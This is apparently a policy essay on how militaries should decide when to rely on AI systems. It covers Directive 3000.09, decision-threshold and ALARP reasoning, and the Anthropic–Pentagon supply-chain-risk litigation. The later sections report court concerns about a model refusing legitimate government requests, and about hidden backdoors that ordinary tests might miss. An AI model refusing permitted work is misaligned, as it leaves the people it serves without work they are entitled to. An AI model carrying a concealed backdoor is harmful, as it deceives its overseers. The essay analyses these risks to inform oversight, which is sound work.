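The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* summarises it as requiring testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require manual control of the weapon. A person can meet the standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon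 that operates by itself.

Public statements have blurred this point. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Yet CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the previous version of the directive contained no such phrase and no such requirement. The official may have described the department's practice accurately, but the department could change a practice more easily than a rule.

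Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three have to approve it again before it is used in operations. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. The department must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last. The public learns much less. The department would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any particular weapon had gone through the review.

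Whether the review applies also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) warns that people disagree about this. The Maven Smart System recommends targets but does not fire weapons, so it appears to fall outside the review. If so, the directive would not have required the Pentagon's strictest check on autonomy for the software involved in the Minab strike.

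NSPM-11 ordered that the directive be updated by 3 September 2026 and reviewed every year. Congress, meanwhile, was drafting its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on the Senate version, which Basumallik and colleagues consider much more detailed than the House's. The House draft would require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force, which would at least make it possible to ask a particular person what they had checked.

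### The case for speed

Supporters of the January strategy argue that delay is also dangerous. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks", in remarks published by the US Air Force's Air University. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Barrier Removal Board, said speed "defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

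There is a good argument for approving new models quickly. Suppose the current model gives 10,000 answers a month and gets 4 percent wrong, while a new one would get 2 percent wrong. Waiting three months for approval would then lead to 600 extra errors. Field use can also provide evidence that no laboratory has, and the strategy calls for feedback from operators within days. Even Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal.

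But the calculation works only if someone knows the two error rates. A newer model usually scores better on general benchmarks but may not be better at a given military task. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Current models may do better, but a range that wide suggests that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it does one kind of work.

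At the earlier pace of 100 trials a day, a team could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for one task in thirty days, but covering dozens of tasks would take a much larger operation. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight in May without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models. They also write that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

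The harm from waiving a check depends on how good the check was. The approval office in the earlier example receives 1,000 systems, 900 of them sound, and passes 95 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the unsound ones. It therefore approves 855 sound systems and 10 unsound ones. If a board exempts a fifth of the systems at random, 864 sound systems and 28 unsound ones enter service. The waivers add 9 sound systems and 18 unsound ones, although the sound systems in the exempt group also arrive sooner. If the office had been passing nearly everything, waiving its review would sacrifice little protection and save time.

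Speed and assurance conflict less if an organisation separates having a model from depending on it. The January strategy requires the latest models to be available within 30 days, but does not oblige every office to use them for every task. Staff could use a new model immediately to summarise open-source news, while a targeting cell kept the version it had already tested. This would meet the target and follow the principle that greater dependence needs stronger grounds. Keeping the older version would take some discipline, because the strategy also criticises working with models that are months old.

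### Whether compliance justifies reliance

Different requirements bear on the decision to rely on a system in different ways.

| What the requirement concerns | Examples | What compliance contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour | Reliability, robustness, safety, testing | Grounds for expecting correct outputs, if the tests match the task |
| Control | Human oversight, governability, controllability | Less dependence on the system, if people can catch or limit its errors |
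| Other values | Privacy, fairness, environmental well-being | Reasons for or against using the system, whether or not its outputs are correct |

Only requirements about expected behaviour can show that an output is likely to be right. Requirements about control reduce the evidence the organisation needs, as the formula for $e$ describes, but only if $c$ has been measured. An organisation can comply with a demand for oversight by appointing a reviewer, but if it never plants errors to see how many the reviewer catches, it does not know whether $c$ is 90 percent or zero.

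Requirements that serve other values matter for separate reasons. A surveillance system can identify people with perfect accuracy and still violate their privacy, so meeting a privacy rule doesn't show that a system is accurate. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new US policy neglects such values and pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

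Some requirements fit more than one row. Fairness is partly about accuracy, because bias often takes the form of more errors for one group or place. Suppose 90 percent of the test images for a vehicle detector come from one region, where it misses 2 percent of vehicles, and the rest come from another, where it misses 32 percent. Its overall miss rate is 5 percent. A rule against unintended bias would require testers to report the two regions separately, and a force about to deploy to the second region would need to know the higher rate.

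Traceability is also partly about expected behaviour. Good records can show that a model's data are old, though they do not make the model more accurate. If the reports about Minab are right, requiring every target to include the date of its evidence would have been more useful there than another general commitment to responsibility. Accountability works more slowly. The prospect of an inquiry may make people more careful, but it gives an officer no information about the recommendation on the screen.

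Compliance therefore justifies reliance only if the requirements include a level of performance that suits the stakes, the evidence covers the task and the version in use, and whoever checks the evidence is willing to fail a bad system. A self-assessment is weak on the last point because the people who complete it usually want the system to pass. An independent assessor who regularly rejects systems provides much better evidence, even to an officer who never sees the results.

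Compliance with the requirements is also not strictly necessary for justified reliance. A unit with excellent evidence that a classifier works would be justified in expecting correct outputs even if its documentation were inadequate. Its commander might still be wrong to use the classifier if doing so broke the law or if nobody could trace a mistake later. In practice, a missing document is often a warning, since a team that cannot say what data it used probably cannot say where the system will fail.

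### Trust as a policy goal

Taddeo and colleagues objected to standards that aim at trust, and their objection covered the European expert group's guidelines, a US executive order, and an engineering report on cybersecurity standards. Policymakers valued trust because people who trust a technology are more likely to adopt it. But a standard that created trust in Taddeo and colleagues' sense would remove the supervision that a system under attack most needs.

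Defenders of the guidelines can reply that they use "trustworthy" in a different sense. Human agency and oversight is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements, so a system that nobody could supervise would not be trustworthy in that sense. A certificate can also describe a system's qualities without implying that people should stop checking it. On this view, much of the dispute is about vocabulary, and Britain avoids it by using "dependable" in JSP 936.

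Despite this reply, users may still become less careful once a system has official approval. A label alone had little effect in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, but participants read only a short description, while soldiers may work for years in an organisation that treats approval as settling whether to trust a system.

NSPM-11 partly follows Taddeo and colleagues' advice, since it calls for controllable systems and sets no goal of increasing users' trust. But they want national security suppliers to develop models in house and specifically for the task, whereas the memorandum's adaptation pillar generally favors commercial or open-source models. The memorandum's phrase "full confidence" refers to whether the tools "will be available when they matter most", not whether their answers will be right.

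Justified confidence is a better goal than trust because it ties people's attitude to the evidence. If a system gets worse, an organisation that aims for trust still has reason to keep users trusting it, while one that aims for justified confidence should want them to rely on it less. The choice of goal also affects what the organisation measures. The January strategy bases future funding mainly on how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. The department could define mission effect to include errors. But if it measured only usage, a system that had deteriorated without its users noticing would look as successful as before.

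## Deciding when to rely on a system

An organisation with good evidence about a system still has to decide what to do with each output. That decision depends on how much harm would come from acting on a wrong output or ignoring a correct one. For example, a warning may be worth a second look even if it is probably false, but a warning that is probably true may still be too doubtful to justify a strike.

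Let $p$ be the chance that an output is right, $C_1$ the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_2$ the cost of ignoring a true one. On average, acting costs $(1-p)C_1$ and ignoring costs $pC_2$, so acting is the better choice only if

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

The earlier rule for automatic responses to cyberattacks has the same form, because stopping an attack prevents the same harm that ignoring it would allow.

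### One flag, two decisions

Suppose 1 in 100 vehicles approaching a military base is hostile, and a classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of hostile vehicles and 95 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 16 percent of its 590 flags are correct.

The commander could respond to a flag by sending a surveillance drone. If missing a hostile vehicle is ten times as bad as wasting a flight, the drone is justified when the probability that the vehicle is hostile is above 1/11, or about 9 percent, and a flagged vehicle meets that threshold. The commander could also order a strike. If hitting a harmless vehicle is 20 times as bad as missing a hostile one, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 percent, and the probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile is far below that.

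Both answers depend on the base rate. The drone flight remains worthwhile as long as at least 1 vehicle in 191 is hostile. A strike based on a single flag would pass the threshold only if more than half of the vehicles were hostile.

A strike that passes the threshold can still be unlawful. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues note in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the law of armed conflict requires all sides to take feasible measures to limit harm to civilians. If a drone could take a closer look without letting the vehicle escape, the commander should send it even when the flag has a 96 percent chance of being correct.

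### What a second check adds

The drone flight also provides new evidence. Suppose its operator identifies hostile vehicles as accurately as the classifier does, and the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If the operator also judges the vehicle hostile, the odds that it is hostile rise by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. If a third source of the same quality, such as intercepted radio traffic, also indicates that the vehicle is hostile, the odds rise by another factor of 19.

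| Sources that agree | Hostile vehicles flagged | Harmless vehicles flagged | Chance the flag is right | Chance if the sources share bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 495 | 16% | 16% |
| Two sources | 90 | 25 | 78% | 43% |
| Three sources | 86 | 1 | 99% | 46% |

When three independent sources agree that a vehicle is hostile, the chance that they are right passes the threshold for a strike. But requiring all three to agree means missing 14 of the 100 hostile vehicles, compared with 5 when the classifier is used alone.

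In the last column, a fifth of the classifier's false alarms come from an outdated register that still lists 99 vehicles as belonging to a militia that has sold them. The other two sources use the same register, so they repeat all 99 errors. The third source barely helps, and a fourth would make the results slightly worse, because each check rules out a few hostile vehicles but none of the 99.

An organisation should count the separate sources of data that support a conclusion, rather than the people or models that agree with it. Hughes and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of several models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Language models trained on much the same text may make the same ones.

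### When nobody can estimate the chance

The rule needs a value for $p$, but past results can be a poor guide to that value when an enemy controls the inputs. Inspecting the model rarely helps either, because people generally cannot understand how advanced machine-learning systems work internally (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025).

A rough range can still settle some decisions. If the commander knows only that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500 vehicles is hostile, a flag has a 4 to 28 percent chance of being right. That rules out a strike but leaves the drone decision open. The commander also needs to know how well supported the range is. Blanchard and colleagues call this the strength of background knowledge, which depends on how relevant the data are, whether the assumptions hold, how well people understand the process and whether experts agree. A range based on last month's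 traffic is weak evidence if the enemy changed its routes this week.

When not even a range is available, one option is to refuse to use the system. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban would need a threshold, which nobody has set. They also think a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm. Refusal is still right where a single mistake would be grave and permanent and a slower method is available.

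Another option is to limit the harm. Blanchard and colleagues list geofencing (confining a weapon to a set area), remote deactivation and limits on how long it operates. A smaller warhead has a similar effect. In cyber defence, an organisation could let a system disconnect no more than five office computers an hour, for ten minutes each. Even if every decision were wrong, the office would lose only 50 minutes of computer time an hour, which a large office could tolerate whatever the value of $p$. The limit has to be in ordinary software outside the model, or whatever corrupts the model might remove the limit too.

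An intelligence agency can limit harm by letting a model add documents to an analyst's reading list but not remove any. A bad model will then waste the analyst's time rather than hide documents, though the analyst will still miss some if the list grows too long.

The organisation can also keep control by having a person approve each action. This makes up for an unknown $p$ only if the person has a real chance of catching errors. Otherwise, limiting the harm that errors can cause is safer than requiring approval.

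### Reducing risk as far as practicable

The threshold rule applies to a system as it stands, but an organisation also has to decide how much effort to put into making it safer. Under British safety law, the standard is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes its definition from a 1949 judgment against the National Coal Board. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE also cites a ruling that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

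In symbols, the owner must take a precaution that costs $K$ and reduces expected harm by $\Delta R$ unless

$$K > d\,\Delta R$$

where $d$ is a number greater than 1 that marks where disproportion becomes gross. Suppose an automated defence wrongly cuts off a military hospital four times a year and does £1 million of harm each time. An extra check would prevent three of the four errors for £6 million a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, because it costs twice as much as it saves, but ALARP would require it if $d$ were 3. A further check that cost £60 million to prevent the last error would be easy to refuse.

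Safety regulators also sort risks into three bands. Some risks are unacceptable, some are low enough to be broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable if the owner has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the idea to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that the bands can apply to risks that nobody can quantify, which makes them attractive for AI.

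In 2022, Taddeo and colleagues proposed adapting the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle to the risk that AI systems in national security will behave unpredictably. They would accept less risk as the decisions a system supports become more consequential. This would allow more risk in a tool that sorts press cuttings than in one that ranks targets. They accept that identifying and reducing the risks would also require further policy, guidance and training.

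Nobody has defined "gross". UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, reproduces guidance that suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. Pipeline operators have decades of comparable cases, but an agency that wants a language model to draft warnings of war has almost none. Without numbers or precedents, officials who already want a system could too easily put its risk in the tolerable band.

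The most extreme harms create another problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if an AI model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite, and so would the risk. The threshold rule has the same problem. If acting on a false alarm would do infinite harm, no evidence short of certainty justifies action. If ignoring a true alarm would also do infinite harm, as a leader might believe of a nuclear attack, the rule gives no answer. ALARP avoids this problem by comparing precautions, but the owner might then decide that further precautions cost too much and deploy a system that could still cause a catastrophe. Such cases therefore need a limit above which a risk is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce.

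### Who sets the costs

Testing the vehicle classifier cannot show whether hitting a harmless vehicle is 20 times as bad as missing a hostile one. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that societies should settle such questions democratically, and that AI companies have been settling them instead. The paper draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, which the public could debate. Governments have not agreed on a comparable figure for AI systems.

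Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that talk of an arms race with China lowers safety standards. In the vehicle example, a commander who decided that missing a hostile vehicle was ten times worse than before would lower the threshold for a strike from 95 to 67 percent, even though the classifier had not improved. The commander might be right if the vehicles had begun to carry much larger bombs. But the change should be based on evidence about the threat, not on a general belief that speed wins wars, and someone other than the commander should review it.

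### The risk of leaving AI out

Existing methods carry risks too, and a tool that is worse than a person at examining an image can still greatly improve the overall result. Suppose analysts have time to read a fifth of the satellite images that arrive, and find 90 percent of the missile launchers in those they read, or 18 percent of all launchers. A classifier that scans every image finds only 70 percent of launchers, but it flags few enough images for analysts to read them all. If analysts read those images instead, they find 63 percent of all launchers.

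Hughes and colleagues found similar pressures in Britain. Analysts told them that lack of time narrows the range of sources they consult, and that publicly available material is underused. They cite an American study estimating that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year, and research across many fields in which statistical tools reliably improved human decisions. But checking the AI's output by hand could use up much of the time it saves.

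*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) works through such a comparison with X-ray images of welds. The paper tests an image classifier on 246 images and compares three options: a human inspector could examine every weld at £350 each, the classifier could decide alone, or the inspector could examine only the welds that the classifier flagged for the two most serious defects.

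| True state of the weld | Inspector only | Classifier only | Classifier, then inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |

The amounts are average costs per image, including repairs and failures. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the combined method is cheapest when more than about 84.5 percent of welds are sound. It does badly on cracked welds because the inspector never sees those that the classifier passes, and the classifier passed 2 of 64 in the test. The researchers also assumed that the inspector makes no mistakes, which favoured the inspector in the comparison.

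They used the same method to decide how much testing is enough. For 100 welds with one serious defect, they calculated that even perfect knowledge of the classifier's reliability would be worth at most £5,107, so testing that cost more would not be worthwhile. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. The legal test is stricter, because it requires the cost to grossly exceed the benefit. The principle of spending on tests that could change the decision is still useful. In the vehicle example, better estimates of the classifier's accuracy matter much more for the drone, whose threshold is close, than for a strike on a single flag.

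People disagree about whether human performance is the right standard. In a policy brief for Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that states should hesitate to replace people with machines that are not more accurate, because adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. In the threshold rule, the same mistake would have a higher $C_1$ if a machine made it. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways, so engineers should hold it to the standards for other safety-critical technology.

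Comparing a system with the people it would assist shows whether adopting it is an improvement, but not whether either is good enough. If officers wrongly identify 10 percent of targets and a model 8 percent, the model is better, but neither is accurate enough to select targets alone. Average error rates also don't show how errors cluster. Ten analysts who each miss 5 percent of launchers will mostly miss different ones, whereas one model with the same error rate, used in ten offices, will miss the same launchers in all of them.

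An organisation that is unsure whether to rely on a new system can run it beside its existing method without acting on the results. The organisation then learns how often the system would have been right, but gets no benefit from it during the trial. This suits long-running work, such as searching an archive or monitoring a border, better than a war that may end within a month.

### Approving a system for a stated use

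In the vehicle example, a useful approval would permit staff to send drones on a single flag but forbid strikes without two further independent sources. It would also specify the model version, the location and the lowest base rate at which the permission holds. An approval that gave only the 95 percent accuracy figure would be nearly useless, even though the figure is true.

Hughes and colleagues propose a similar approach for British intelligence, with two layers. A central programme would accredit AI systems that meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency and have their known biases documented. Each agency would then decide whether a system suited a particular problem, using a process accredited by the central programme. When they wrote in 2024, the British government had no formally agreed technical standards or accreditation process for such systems.

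The division makes sense because a central office cannot know every use and an agency's own staff may be too keen to approve their tools. Its weakness is that it relies mostly on the second layer, the agencies' own judgement. A model could meet the central requirements and still perform very badly on an agency's particular problem, so the programme needs to examine some of the agencies' actual decisions as well as their written procedures.

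Approval should also cover whether to use AI at all. Hughes and colleagues advise analysts that using a model nobody can explain adds unnecessary risk if an explainable method could answer the question just as fully. For example, a person with a photograph may be enough to count the ships in a small harbour.

### Telling ministers how uncertain a judgement is

British analysts convey uncertainty to ministers with the Probability Yardstick, which ties phrases to ranges of probability. A 16 percent chance, for example, is "highly unlikely", and a 99 percent chance is "almost certain". They also give ministers a separate rating of how confident they are in the analysis.

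Hughes and colleagues would fit AI into this practice by simplifying technical information in stages. The analyst receives technical measures, such as error rates at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. The analyst reduces these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating helps determine the wording the minister reads.

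Readers could mistake a rating of the model for a rating of the judgement. The vehicle classifier is accurate, yet a flagged vehicle is highly unlikely to be hostile because few vehicles are. The analyst has to account for this base rate before choosing a phrase to describe the likelihood, and the minister should hear how likely the vehicle is to be hostile rather than how accurate the classifier is.

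Hughes and colleagues suggest guidance on when to tell ministers that AI was used. They do not want every use mentioned, because a note about a minor one could confuse ministers or lead them to give the AI's contribution too much weight. The case for disclosure is strongest when a mistake by the AI would invalidate the conclusion, because a minister who knows the conclusion depends on AI can ask what else supports it.

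The exercise with 16 senior officials showed how hard this communication can be. All were uncomfortable with outputs nobody could interpret. They saw AI as a good reason to start an investigation but not enough for high-stakes action, a distinction similar to that between the drone and the strike. People with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

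Hughes and colleagues recommend basic training for such officials, along with short, optional briefings from experts just before important meetings. They expect that the briefings may become unnecessary as ministers get used to AI. But frequent use does not show that a system is right, so stopping the briefings because of familiarity alone would be a mistake. A better reason to stop would be a record of assessments that turned out well.

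### When to stop

An approval should state in advance what would end it. Di Francesco and colleagues call for a new review when monitoring reveals problems, the model is retrained, or operations change enough to undermine the original assumptions. In military use, such changes include a new region, a new enemy tactic, and the loss of an independent source.

Some conditions can be numerical. Suppose drones check every vehicle that the classifier flags, and 16 percent of flags are right on average. The base could stop automatic drone flights whenever fewer than 9 flags in a batch of 100 are right. If the classifier were working as expected, that would happen by chance in less than 2 percent of batches. If the share of correct flags fell to 5 percent because hostile vehicles had become rarer, more than 90 percent of batches would trigger the rule.

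This check doesn't cover the vehicles that the classifier clears. If the enemy found a paint scheme that hid its trucks from the classifier, the only sign would be a smaller share of hostile vehicles among those flagged, and a rise in hostile traffic could mask that drop. The base would also have to inspect some cleared vehicles at random. If 1 in 2,000 cleared vehicles were hostile, it would take thousands of inspections to notice even a large increase, so testing the classifier on known vehicles would be quicker.

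To stop using a system, an organization also needs another way to do the work. A base that has dismissed its guards cannot easily suspend the classifier that replaced them, even with a clear rule for when to do so. The cost of relying on a system therefore includes keeping the older method in working order.

### Decisions to use force

The hardest case is a decision to go to war. Erskine's report collects proposals on this from a research project that Australia's defence department funded between 2022 and 2025. The proposals come from separate policy briefs, and some are in tension with each other.

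The sociologist Jenny Davis wants states to ban the automation of decisions to resort to force, and to put senior officers and intelligence specialists at the centre of those decisions rather than technicians who understand the software but not the conflict. The American and Chinese leaders took a similar position on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when they jointly affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use them, as Saltini and Pan (2024) recount in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. A ban that extended beyond nuclear weapons would have to deal with automatic defences, since a ship's gun that shoots down an approaching aircraft may start a war.

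A ban on automation would still let AI advise leaders. Erskine worries that they may treat a prediction as more certain than it is, which would make starting a war seem more permissible, and that they may feel the machine shares their responsibility. Erskine recommends teaching leaders that the outputs are guesses from data and designing systems to remind them. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike, which suggests that reminders alone are a weak safeguard.

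Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear weapons, would instead restrict what leaders do with AI-assisted warnings. Zala recommends using AI for tasks such as working out evasive manoeuvres during an attack and verifying arms-control agreements. The threshold rule supports this approach. Wars are too rare for anyone to estimate $p$ well, so leaders should prefer responses that do little harm if the warning is false. They still need to choose carefully, because moving bombers out of danger may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. Zala says countries without nuclear weapons should also assess the risks of using AI for early warning, because their allies may act on the results. If two allies use the same model or data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

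Other contributors propose new institutions. Mitja Sienknecht recommends an oversight body with technical, legal, political and military expertise to advise those who decide on the use of force. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams suggest an independent regulator, perhaps modelled on nuclear safety regulators, to ensure that experts assess a system's risks and reassess them at set points in its life. A regulator could do most of this work before a crisis, whereas an advisory body might have only minutes to advise.

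AI could also make war less likely. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that it might help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that an opponent is acting out of fear. They base this on thought experiments about past crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the benefit is unproven. Using AI this way carries modest risk if the system only suggests another interpretation, but more if leaders treat its account of an opponent's thinking as fact.

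Careful procedures take time, and Osonde Osoba describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient oversight slows a state's response enough to weaken deterrence. An enemy that expects a slow reply may be more willing to attack. But haste can impair leaders' judgement, and governments could measure this effect in advance. Neil Renic proposes virtual-reality exercises that vary the speed of a crisis to find the point at which leaders lose real control. If their judgement fails when they have less than ten minutes, a procedure that gives them five needs changing before anyone relies on it.

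## Relying on the company that supplies the model

Most security organisations buy their language models, so they also rely on the companies that make them. They need the maker to report test results truthfully, not change the model's behaviour without telling them, set usage limits compatible with the mission, and keep supplying the model, because even a careful approval is useless if the organisation loses access.

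The first two affect whether the model's outputs are right, and the last two affect whether there will be any outputs. An organisation can have excellent grounds for expecting a model to work and poor grounds for expecting to keep it. Let $a$ be the chance that the model stays available, $v$ the share of missile launchers that analysts find with it and $w$ the share they find without it. On average they will find

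$$a\,v + (1-a)\,w$$

In the earlier satellite example, analysts found 63 percent of launchers with a classifier and 18 percent without it. If they have a 90 percent chance of keeping the classifier, they should expect to find 58.5 percent on average. Further testing would improve the estimate of $v$ but not of $a$. The average also does not show when analysts might lose the classifier. A dispute over usage limits is most likely when an organisation wants to do something new, as it may in a war.

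### The dispute over contract terms

The best-documented case is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

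In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance with AI. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. These statements suggest that the two sides disagreed more about who could rule out a use of Claude than about any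 use the Pentagon planned.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

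Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two different laws. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

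### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law before her concerned an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, not a supplier who openly insisted on contract terms.

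By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before it enters service. The government still worried that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could do the same. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

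On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this case fell under a broader law from 2018. The majority read that law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

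The majority was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court noted that restrictions Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits on its product.

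The Washington ruling leaves that designation in force but does not overturn Lin's decision on the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

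### Whether the Pentagon had good grounds for distrust

The appeals court's concern about shutdowns is reasonable, since a commander cannot rely on a model that refuses legitimate orders any more than on one that crashes. The contractual limits could not make Claude stop, because nothing in the software enforced them, but refusals that Anthropic trained into the model can. Such refusals also occur by accident. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement.

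Testers can measure how often a model refuses requests. If a version answers 300 representative mission prompts without refusing, its refusal rate on such prompts is probably below 1 percent. A contract clause permitting all lawful uses would not provide that evidence. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" whatever the contract said.

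The worry about hidden changes also has some basis, because ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate. That finding settles a legal question but does not prove that the tests would find sabotage. The same uncertainty applies to every supplier, though. Anthropic differed from the others by refusing openly, which is weak evidence of secret sabotage because a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. The day after the designation, Michael himself told Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

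The Pentagon had a better argument about supply. A buyer that may need to use a product in ways its supplier forbids has good reason to switch suppliers, however honest the current one is. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. This argument justifies ending a contract, but it does not justify barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order.

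The government, not Anthropic, cut off the service during the dispute. Two federal agencies suspended or blocked access on the day of Trump's order. On 2 March, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This work would have been more useful before they began to depend on Claude. An estimate of $a$ therefore has to include the chance that an organisation's own government will order it to stop using a model.

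### The maker or the state

The threshold rule from the previous section helps divide responsibility between the company and the state. The company knows a lot about $p$, the chance that an output is right, because it trained the model and has seen it fail for many users. The state knows the mission and has to answer for the harm a mistake causes.

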